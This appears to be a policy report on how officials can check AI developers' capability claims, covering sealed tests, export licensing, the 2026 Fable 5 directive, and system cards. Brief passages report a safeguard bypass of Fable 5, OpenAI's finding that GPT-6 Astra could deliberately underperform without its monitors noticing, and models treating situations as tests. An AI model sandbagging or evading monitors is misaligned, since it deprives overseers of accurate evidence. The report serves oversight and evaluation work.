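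An honest demonstrator can still mislead an audience. Higginbotham said that the people behind these detectors may have believed in them at first because of the ideomotor effect, in which people who expect something to move make tiny muscle movements without realising it. An AI engineer who expects a model to succeed can also influence the result, for example by rewording a prompt after each failure and remembering only the final version. Unlike the detectors, advanced AI models really can do many of the things their makers show, so officials shouldn't assume that an impressive demonstration is fake.

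### Outputs that can be checked

When a bomb detector's aerial swings towards a box, someone has to open the box to find out whether the detector is right. Some AI outputs are much easier to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 1,022,117 takes a while, but anyone given the answer, 1,009 and 1,013, can check it in a minute without having to trust whoever or whatever produced it.

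A working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to do something its user shouldn't be able to do, can be almost as easy to check. Government specialists can install the affected software on an isolated computer, run the exploit and see whether it takes control. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line or use a program such as Lean to verify each step. They also need to confirm that the statement proved is the one the company announced.

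With outputs like these, it doesn't matter how many attempts the company hid. Even if only one of 10,000 attempts produced a working exploit, the owners of the software still need to fix the flaw. But the check doesn't reveal who or what produced the exploit. A human expert could have written it, or the model could have copied it from a website. To show that the model can find such flaws by itself, the company needs to provide evidence of how this one was found.

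### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries that affected the security of some current encryption. It urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that the companies had warned the government privately, and that the NSA believed adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

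Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists. He said it affected algorithms in current use but declined to name them or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He also distinguished it from Anthropic's research, published that Monday, on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer standards. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

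On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

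Martin doesn't explain how the NCSC checked the discovery. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, whose mathematicians could have verified the mathematics if the NSA shared it. Their confirmation would be strong evidence, because a mathematical argument is just as valid when it comes from a company with something to sell. If the NSA shared only its conclusions, the NCSC was passing on an ally's judgement. Whitehouse's use of the word "valid" suggests, but doesn't prove, that British experts had seen the mathematics.

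This matters most to governments outside the two countries. By 5 December an official in Oslo could point to statements from Anthropic, OpenAI, the NSA and the NCSC. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office had also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). If everyone outside the companies relied on one check by the NSA, the official should count the government statements as one confirmation.

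The agencies had reasons both to publicise the discovery and to keep quiet about it. They want organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography sooner, and Whitehouse used the news to insist that Britain's deadlines "aren't optional". But the NSA and GCHQ also intercept foreign communications, which becomes harder when a warning leads other countries to improve their encryption. The companies are bringing forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is expensive, which suggests they believe the weaknesses are real. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, which fits Whitehouse's view that there is no immediate threat.

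The public evidence that the weaknesses exist is good, but the evidence about what the models can do is much weaker. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that the models had found the weaknesses. This may well be right, but the joint statement credits researchers who were testing the models. That wording would also be accurate if mathematicians had chosen the target, suggested the approach and corrected the model's mistakes.

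The companies also didn't disclose how often their models could repeat the result. Two separate discoveries make luck a less likely explanation, but the statement doesn't specify whether both companies found the same weaknesses, how many algorithms they examined or how many attempts failed. If a model examined 500 algorithms and found a flaw in one, the flaw would be real, but the model would be a much less reliable codebreaker than the announcement might suggest.

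The companies published nothing about the cost either. A criminal group could afford to repeat a discovery that took $10,000 of computing, but probably not one that took $50 million. Whitehouse said he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses, but outsiders have no figures to check that against. The companies have a good reason to keep their methods secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But they could tell an allied government how many attempts they made, how many hours their staff worked and roughly what it cost, without explaining how the attack works.

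A government can decide whether to replace its encryption before it has those answers, but it needs them to decide how tightly to restrict the models or to estimate how soon other developers' models will have the same capability.

### Turning a demonstration into a test

Officials who are offered a demonstration can ask the company to run it the way Sandia tested the LifeGuard. The testers used a sealed, randomly generated schedule to decide which crate the person would hide in, and nobody learned the full results until the end.

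To test a hacking model, a ministry's own specialists could build 20 small test networks, keep the designs secret and seal the descriptions in envelopes. On the day of the test, an official draws ten by lot, so the company can't rehearse the tasks or pick ones that suit its model. The company should agree in writing beforehand that such tasks are fair, because people make excuses after a failed test. The LifeGuard's operator blamed the sharp edges of the crates, although its maker had advertised that the device had "no known countermeasures". When soldiers in the Mexican GT200 trial asked for a different arrangement of the boxes, the testers had them sign a statement that the new layout would not hinder the detector.

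A sealed task is especially easy to set in cryptography. If a company says it can break a type of encryption, government cryptographers can create a new key, encrypt a random message and give the company only the encrypted text and whatever information would normally be public. If the company returns the message, it has shown that it can break that encryption without revealing its method. If the claimed weakness means an attack needs less computation but is still impractical, the cryptographers could use a shorter key, although success would then be weaker evidence about the encryption people actually use.

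The official should also ask for repeats, preferably on different tasks. If the official chooses ten tasks and sees every result, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding on three or more.

The test also needs a control, to show what would happen without the ability in question. The bomb-detector trials used guessing as the control, because its success rate is easy to calculate. Nobody can calculate how often a mediocre model would break into a network, so the officials need to run an older model on the same tasks with the same tools. They could also ask the company's engineers to try the tasks without a model, to see how much of the work they can do themselves.

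To test a claim that a model can spot software flaws, officials can give it 20 programs, ten with a flaw and ten with the flaw fixed, and ask it whether each one is flawed. A model that calls every program flawed will get ten right. A model that guesses at random will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

Finally, the officials should take away a full log, from the opening of the first envelope to the end of the last attempt. It should include every input, output, command and restart, anything staff typed or changed, and the amount of computing used. The log can reveal that an engineer gave the model a hint, or that the model looked up an answer online. It can't prove which checkpoint was running, because the company still controls the computers.

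A company may refuse some of these requests, possibly for good reasons such as cost or protecting trade secrets. The official can still record exactly what happened, for instance that the company chose the task, that the visitors saw one success and that nobody told them how many attempts came before it.

The official also needs to consider what the people operating the model want. Sandia trusted its negative result partly because the LifeGuard's operator was a manager from the company that made it, who had a strong incentive to make it work. Similarly, if a company is trying to impress a ministry and its own engineers can't get the model to complete the sealed tasks, the failures are good evidence that the model isn't as capable as the company claims. But if the company wants its model to look harmless, its engineers can fail by not trying hard, and the official may not be able to tell even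 from a complete log.

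## How export licensing checks a seller's account

Exporters of sensitive goods also have a reason to make a product, or its buyer, look harmless. Governments have dealt with this for decades through export licensing, in which officials rely mostly on documents from the applicant. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS can't inspect that many products and buyers in person, so it relies on exporters to tell the truth and checks a small share of them.

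### From the data sheet to the site visit

An exporter first classifies the product by comparing its specifications with the government's control list, and can ask BIS for a ruling. The list describes goods by technical characteristics. A machine tool, for example, may need a licence if it cuts more precisely than a stated limit. The seller supplies the specifications, but anyone who has the machine can measure how precisely it cuts.

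The exporter then tells BIS who will receive the product and what they will use it for, and the buyer often has to sign a statement. Honest buyers and buyers that plan to break their word will both sign a promise not to pass the product to an army, so the signature alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported in December 2023 that BIS approved most requests to transfer controlled technology to Chinese companies, even though the companies were likely to break their promises not to share it with China's defence sector.

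Officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review an application. They may know something about the buyer that the exporter left out or never knew.

If BIS has doubts about a buyer, it can send someone to visit before the product ships, in a pre-licence check. After delivery, officials can make a post-shipment verification to see whether the product is where it should be and whether the buyer is using it as promised. They give each visit one of three ratings, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officials could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or they could not find the business. The "unverified" rating keeps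 a failed visit from being recorded as a clean result. A ministry that asks for access to an AI model and doesn't get it could use the same category.

### What the visits find

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 took place before shipment, roughly one for every 565 licence applications. The other 1,786 took place after shipment, when a bad result could lead to punishment but could no longer keep the product from the buyer.

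The inspector general's auditors looked at 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS was already refusing licences for high-risk exports to both countries, so its staff concentrated on goods that might get there through a third country. BIS staff rated 544 checks (80%) favourable, 38 (6%) unfavourable because they found signs of a violation, and 94 (14%) unverified because they failed to complete the check.

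BIS staff had picked the cases they considered risky, so the 6% does not estimate how many exports are diverted. They also picked cases inconsistently. One specialist searched shipments that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Most of those interviewed were unaware of the Bureau's targeting guidelines or did not use them. The unfavourable share rose from 1% in 2022 to 7% in 2023, but it is unclear from these figures whether diversion had increased or staff had become better at choosing cases.

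The State Department checks arms exports through a separate programme called Blue Lantern. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that more than a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2024 were unfavourable, and less than a third the next year. These rates also depend on which cases officials choose to check.

BIS has a small staff for this work. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, counted 585 funded positions across the whole Bureau in 2024, up from 403 in 2013.

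The visits also need the host government's consent, because American officials have no authority to enter a factory in another country. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges them, and for years it delayed many. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to obtain. After another 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List, which requires licences for many more products. By December China had allowed enough visits for BIS to take about two dozen Chinese organisations off the Unverified List. Russia had not, and BIS moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List.

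BIS could discourage delay because Chinese companies wanted American goods. An outside government can put similar pressure on an AI developer only if the developer wants something from that government, such as customers or permission to sell.

### The encryption questionnaire

The closest precedent for assessing an AI model from documents is the review of encryption software. Exporters answer the Bureau of Industry and Security's technical questionnaire, *Supplement No. 6 to Part 742*, in which they must describe the product, attach its specifications, disclose any earlier classifications, and list its encryption algorithms and key lengths. Officials can usually classify the software from these answers without running it.

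This works because the strength of encryption depends largely on features that its designers chose. A company knows which algorithm it built in, and a government laboratory with a copy of the program can test whether the company's account is true. That account stays true until engineers change the encryption, so patches, upgrades and new releases that don't change it need no new classification, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2017).

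AI developers choose a model's size, training data and computing power, so they can report these accurately. But they have to test the finished model to find out whether it can break into a network, and even an honest answer can be wrong. A model can also gain a dangerous ability between two checkpoints without anyone intending it. A government that applied the encryption rule on new releases to AI models could miss the change it was worried about.

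The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reduced the paperwork for encryption products. It ended a 30-day wait for technical review of less sensitive products (BIS, 2010) and dropped reporting requirements for certain others (BIS, 2021). For the least sensitive group, it accepts a data sheet or an explanatory letter instead of the questionnaire. Officials can sort encryption products this way because they know which features matter. They have no similar list of features for AI models that would let them rule out a dangerous capability from documents alone.

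### What a signed answer is worth

A written answer about a product's design is good evidence if officials can test a sample and punish a lie. American exporters do face penalties. One man on the Bureau's list of convictions for 2025 filed false export documents for a stolen-car smuggling operation and received six months of home confinement and a $4,000 fine. Companies can pay far more for illegal exports. In February 2026 Applied Materials settled for $252 million over chipmaking equipment it had sent to a company on the Entity List.

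An exporter's answer about what a buyer will do later is much weaker evidence, even if the exporter believes it. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, paperwork naming those companies as buyers did not show where the servers would end up. Officials can check a buyer's promise about later use only if they visit the buyer, and only as of the day they visit.

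The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work poorly for software because end-use monitoring relies on physical inventories and serial numbers. This is a serious problem for weights, since anyone who holds them can copy them. API use is easier to monitor because the developer can log it, but a government sees those logs only if the developer shares them.

An outside government usually can't punish a foreign developer for a false statement. The EU is a partial exception because the AI Act lets the Commission fine a company that gives misleading answers to a formal request for information. A ministry that is also a customer could write the company's answers into the contract. Otherwise the company risks little more than its reputation and future business, so the official should give the company's answers less weight than BIS can give an American exporter's.

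### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 came with strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other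 companies also contacted officials.

The two sides gave different accounts of the next day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that it had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

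At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, because US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

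Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had regularly sent such letters to stop chip sales to certain Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that a user who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so Anthropic may not have exported anything. A former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary access. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear.

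The directive also skipped the steps that normally give licensing officials their evidence. Anthropic had not applied for a licence or answered a technical questionnaire. The models had no obvious classification either, because the administration had dropped a Biden-era rule on weights in May 2025.

### What the government knew

The government is known to have had Amazon's report. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Officials may have had other evidence, but Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Sacks described a much graver threat, writing that the bypass enabled the "operability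 of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic disputed how much the report showed, saying that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that in the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She had read the report, but she received it from Anthropic, which had an interest in finding a sympathetic expert.

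Some of the dispute came from confusing two claims. The first was that people could get around Fable's safeguards in at least one way, and Amazon's report was good evidence for it. Anthropic had never promised otherwise, and had said at launch that perfect protection was probably impossible. The second, more important claim was that the bypass gave users hacking abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. If much weaker models can produce the same output, that output is almost no evidence for this claim. Anthropic's tests show that Amazon's examples were unremarkable, but they don't rule out that a skilled attacker could have got further with the same technique.

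*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between restricting a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do and restricting any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's comparison with other models matters a great deal under the first policy but hardly at all under the second. The administration had published no standard, but an official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This suggests that the comparison should have mattered.

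An outside government with a copy of Amazon's report could have checked part of Anthropic's case by giving the same software to GPT-5.5 or another model still on sale. It could not have tested the bypass, because Fable 5 was offline. The EU had even less evidence, because the directive took away the access to Mythos that Anthropic had just offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

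The US government already distrusted Anthropic and might well have issued the directive on weak evidence. Allied officials therefore could not safely assume that Washington had a good reason for disrupting a leading American company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

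### The partial release and the lifting of controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by 14 June, but the talks ended two days later without agreement. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed under the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list contained over 100 US companies and federal agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place.

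The government had released the version with fewer safeguards first, but only to users it had approved. Licensing officials often decide this way, because a product that is dangerous in the wrong hands may be acceptable with a known buyer. An ally could infer that Washington trusted the approved organisations, but not that it had changed its assessment of what the model could do.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic still offered Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. He kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's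 Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. The company reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. That figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop new ones.

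According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when Lutnick restricted it. Anthropic's announcement included no figures from CAISI's tests, so a foreign official who relied on it had only the company's summary of another government's findings.

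## Reading the developer's own test results

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced that it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI defines this level in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can attack many well-protected systems by finding unknown flaws and devising ways to use them, without step-by-step human direction. A foreign ministry that wants to know whether Astra can do this may have little evidence beyond the card.

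Outsiders can criticise the tests described in a system card, and repeat some of them, only if the card gives enough detail to interpret the numbers.

### What a card has to state

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting such tests after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Their checklist has 28 questions, but some are alternatives, so a company never has to answer all of them for one test. They wrote it for chemical and biological tests but think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could meet it in full and still have run a poor test.

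An official can start with seven points, most of which are on that checklist.

| What the card should state | What can go wrong if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Which checkpoint the company tested | The company may have released a stronger one. |
| Which safeguards were active | A refusal can look like an inability. |
| Which tools and how much computing the model had | A low score may only reflect a small budget. |
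| How many runs there were and how they became one score | The best of 16 attempts can look like a typical attempt. |
| Who or what graded the answers | A careless grader can distort every result. |
| How well people do on the same tasks | A score of 40% could be far above or far below an expert's. |
| Which result would have changed the company's conclusion | The company can decide what counts as dangerous after it sees the score. |

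OpenAI warns in the Astra card that the scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released, and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across its system cards because its graders and datasets change. An official who plots a trend using one number from each card may be comparing different tests. OpenAI also edits cards after publication, so an official who cites one should keep a dated copy. On 22 September, for example, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had run with the wrong configuration.

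"Safeguards off" can mean that only some safeguards were removed. When OpenAI tested how well Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, it left out the external filters used in the finished product. The model still had its refusal training, which makes it harder for testers to find out what a model can do.

OpenAI dealt with refusals by counting them as successes, according to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. If a model refuses 20 tasks out of 100 and completes 40 of the rest, this rule gives it 60% instead of 40%. The rule is cautious for a company deciding how many safeguards it needs, but the score is no longer a lower bound on the model's ability, because it includes tasks the model never completed. Martino Lena considers the rule defensible but objects that OpenAI doesn't identify it in the card as a judgement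 about which error is worse. An official can get round the problem by asking for the number of refusals separately.

To interpret a score, a government also needs to know the highest score achievable on the test. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra scored 100% on one test, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. ExploitGym consists of 898 real software flaws, and its creators told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60–70% of them let an attacker run code of their choice, which the test requires. If OpenAI used the full set under the standard conditions, Astra succeeded on roughly 61–71% of the flaws where success was possible.

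The number of attempts behind a score can make an even bigger difference. Epoch AI found that the AI Security Institute reports the average result of single attempts at its hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models eight tries at each task in one of its tests, and OpenAI scored one set of exercises on 12 tries and another on 16. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts would score 10% by the institute's method, 57% with eight tries, 72% with 12 and 81% with 16.

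OpenAI had defined the Critical level before it tested Astra, which made it harder to adjust the definition to suit the result. But terms in the definition such as "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, based on several days of tests and expert assessments. Twenty-seven days later it reported that the model had reached that level. The August claim was much weaker, since a company may be unable to rule out an ability that its model doesn't have.

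McCaslin and colleagues want companies to state which results would show that a model has a capability and which would show that it doesn't. Companies should also report whether they wrote this down before testing, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. If a company's model card omits any of this, an official can ask for it.

### How a truthful card can mislead

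The least visible problem is weak elicitation. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers didn't get the best out of it, or that its safeguards interfered, and McCaslin and colleagues note that readers often can't tell which. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5, especially at exploiting flaws. Anthropic also said it had not specifically trained Opus 5 for hacking, so the scores don't show how good the model might become with that training. This matters less while Anthropic keeps the weights secure, but someone who stole them could do the training.

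A model may also do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI was testing whether the model could do this, so the result doesn't show that it did so in the hacking tests. Still, a company that reports a low score should explain how it checked for deliberate underperformance.

Anthropic takes a related measurement of how often a model treats a situation as a test and lets that affect what it does. In an automated audit of behaviour, Mythos 5.2 did this in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit examined the model's behaviour rather than its hacking ability, but a reader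 of hacking scores would need the same information.

A company can also test an early checkpoint and release a later one, as happened with some of the published comparisons of Mythos Preview. The reason is often innocent, because tests take time and training continues meanwhile. The official can ask the company to repeat two or three of the hardest tests on the released version. If the scores are much higher, the rest of the card is out of date as well.

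Moving a threshold is harder to judge. Suppose a company's policy is to treat any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test as dangerous, and its new model scores 55%. The company then announces that the test was too easy and raises the threshold to 70%. It may be right about the test, but it would have had less reason to look for faults if the model had scored 45%. The official should therefore compare the card with the last version of the policy that the company published before running the test. The company should also be able to name the faulty tasks and show how older models score without them.

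Some tests become too easy to be useful. In June 2026, Epoch AI described ExploitBench as one of the new tests that could still reveal large gaps between models. Less than three months later, Astra scored 100% on it. If another model also scores 100%, an official can't conclude that the two are equally capable.

The highest score a model can realistically get on a test is often below 100%. In CyberGym, a test based on 1,507 past software flaws, about 5% of the descriptions are too vague for a model to know which flaw to look for. Epoch AI therefore treated 95% as the maximum score, and suspected that the true maximum was even lower. OpenAI has retired two of its older tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, explaining in the card that recent models do so well on them.

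The last problem is that developers can choose which results to report. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research that found some companies reported dangerous-capability results only for models with safeguards already applied. In ordinary performance tests, companies have also tried several versions of a model to get the best score on a test, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. Companies sometimes also alter public tests. OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in one biology test into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Readers who didn't notice the change might compare the new scores with scores from the original version.

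### What an unreported test means

Suppose a company publishes the results of nine hacking tests, and an official knows of a tenth that isn't among them. Economists have studied this kind of silence since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers about a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it to buyers at no cost.

A hypothetical safety test shows how their argument applies to AI companies. Scores range from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and a higher score means a safer model. If officials assumed that silent companies had an average score of 50, every company with a score above 50 would publish it. The silent companies would then have scores between 0 and 50, with an average of 25, so those above 25 would want to publish too. This continues until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. An official who understands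 this can assume that a silent company scored 0.

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that the argument fails if buyers don't know whether the seller has measured the quality. A company with a bad score can then withhold it, and buyers can't distinguish that company from one that never ran the test.

Suppose that 75 out of 100 companies have run the safety test, and that a company without a result can't prove that it has none. Companies with scores below about 33 will now stay silent. That is about 25 companies, a third of the 75, with an average score of about 17. The other 25 silent companies haven't run the test, and their models would score 50 on average, so the average for all 50 is about 33. Publishing therefore helps companies that score above 33, hurts those that score below it, and makes no difference to a company at 33.

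An official who knew these numbers would conclude that there was a 50% chance a silent company was hiding a bad result. If 96 of the 100 companies had run the test, only those scoring below about 17 would withhold their results, but the chance that a silent company was hiding a bad result would rise to 80%. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of a bad result when the company is more likely to have run the test.

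The official should therefore ask the company in writing whether it ran the tenth test. If the company says yes but withholds the result, the official can distinguish it from companies that never ran the test and can assume the worst about the result. If it says no, the official at least has a written record of that answer.

Dropping a test that the company reported for its previous model is more suspicious than leaving out one it has never reported, because the company clearly knows how to run the dropped test. But an official needs to read the whole card, including the detailed results, before concluding that a result is missing. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the Mythos 5.1 card that the model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on "almost all" of the hacking tests in the card, and named four of them. It didn't name CyScenarioBench, which was one of the five tests in the Opus 5 card.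 Mythos 5.1 may not have substantially outperformed Opus 5 on that test, or Anthropic may have been giving only examples.

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a seller has the information, but AI companies decide which tests to run. A company that expects an embarrassing result can avoid it by not running the test, so "we have no result" isn't always an innocent answer. The official can then ask why the company didn't run the test and whether it would let someone else run it.

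The theory also assumes that everyone knows which results the seller wants to hide. A company that leaves out a biological weapons test probably isn't hiding a reassuring result. With hacking tests, a company may gain by making its model look either stronger or weaker than it is, so a missing score could be high or low.

Some details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave these out of the public card, give them to an independent body such as AISI, and print a statement from that body in the card. Security is a much weaker excuse for refusing to show a result to any government than for refusing to publish it.

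### An outside review of the Mythos evidence

Outside reviewers sometimes examine a company's claims, so a ministry may not have to read a card alone. The official needs to know what those reviewers saw. Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually give reviewers private information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public. They also found that a company can strongly influence a review's scope and timing, and whether its results are published. They warn that a review can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, and want its findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

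In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed Anthropic's claims about Mythos, relying mainly on public evidence. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, and Epoch examined each skill separately.

For exploitation, it combined about 15 hacking tests into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with a range of one to five. Mythos Preview's lead was especially large on some of the hardest tests, including AISI's network simulations, which Anthropic did not run. These results are good evidence that the improvement was real, but they don't establish its exact size.

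The evidence about finding flaws was much less clear. Epoch found that every test of this skill was too easy for recent models, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had disclosed. In April the number was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. Mythos Preview came out in April, and organisations with access to it were using it to search their software for flaws. However, Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for this work, and with that much computing power, earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

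The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than the earlier tools. One heavily checked program isn't enough to settle whether it does, but the result fits Epoch's view that AI models were already very good at finding flaws. Epoch thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

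Epoch still had to take several numbers on trust. It copied OpenAI's results from the company's system cards. XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, had published a chart of results from its own private test, and Epoch could not confirm any details beyond the chart. For one of Anthropic's tests, Epoch recorded a score of 100% based on a remark that the model had exploited "every vulnerability tested". If Anthropic tested only some of the 405 programs in the set, the score applies only to those.

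On ExploitBench, Epoch had only the average result on each task for the April version of Mythos Preview, the model the argument was about. It could download the full runs of every other model it included. A reviewer with the full runs can look for lucky guesses, faulty tasks and answers copied from the internet, which averages don't reveal.

An official can rely on Epoch's conclusion that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, since tests by several organisations support it. But Epoch's review and Anthropic's own results aren't two independent confirmations, because some of the review's numbers came from Anthropic.

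### The EU's requests of October 2026

An official who finds gaps in a card can usually only ask the company to fill them, but the European Commission can demand answers. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions. More than 30 companies received requests, and EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

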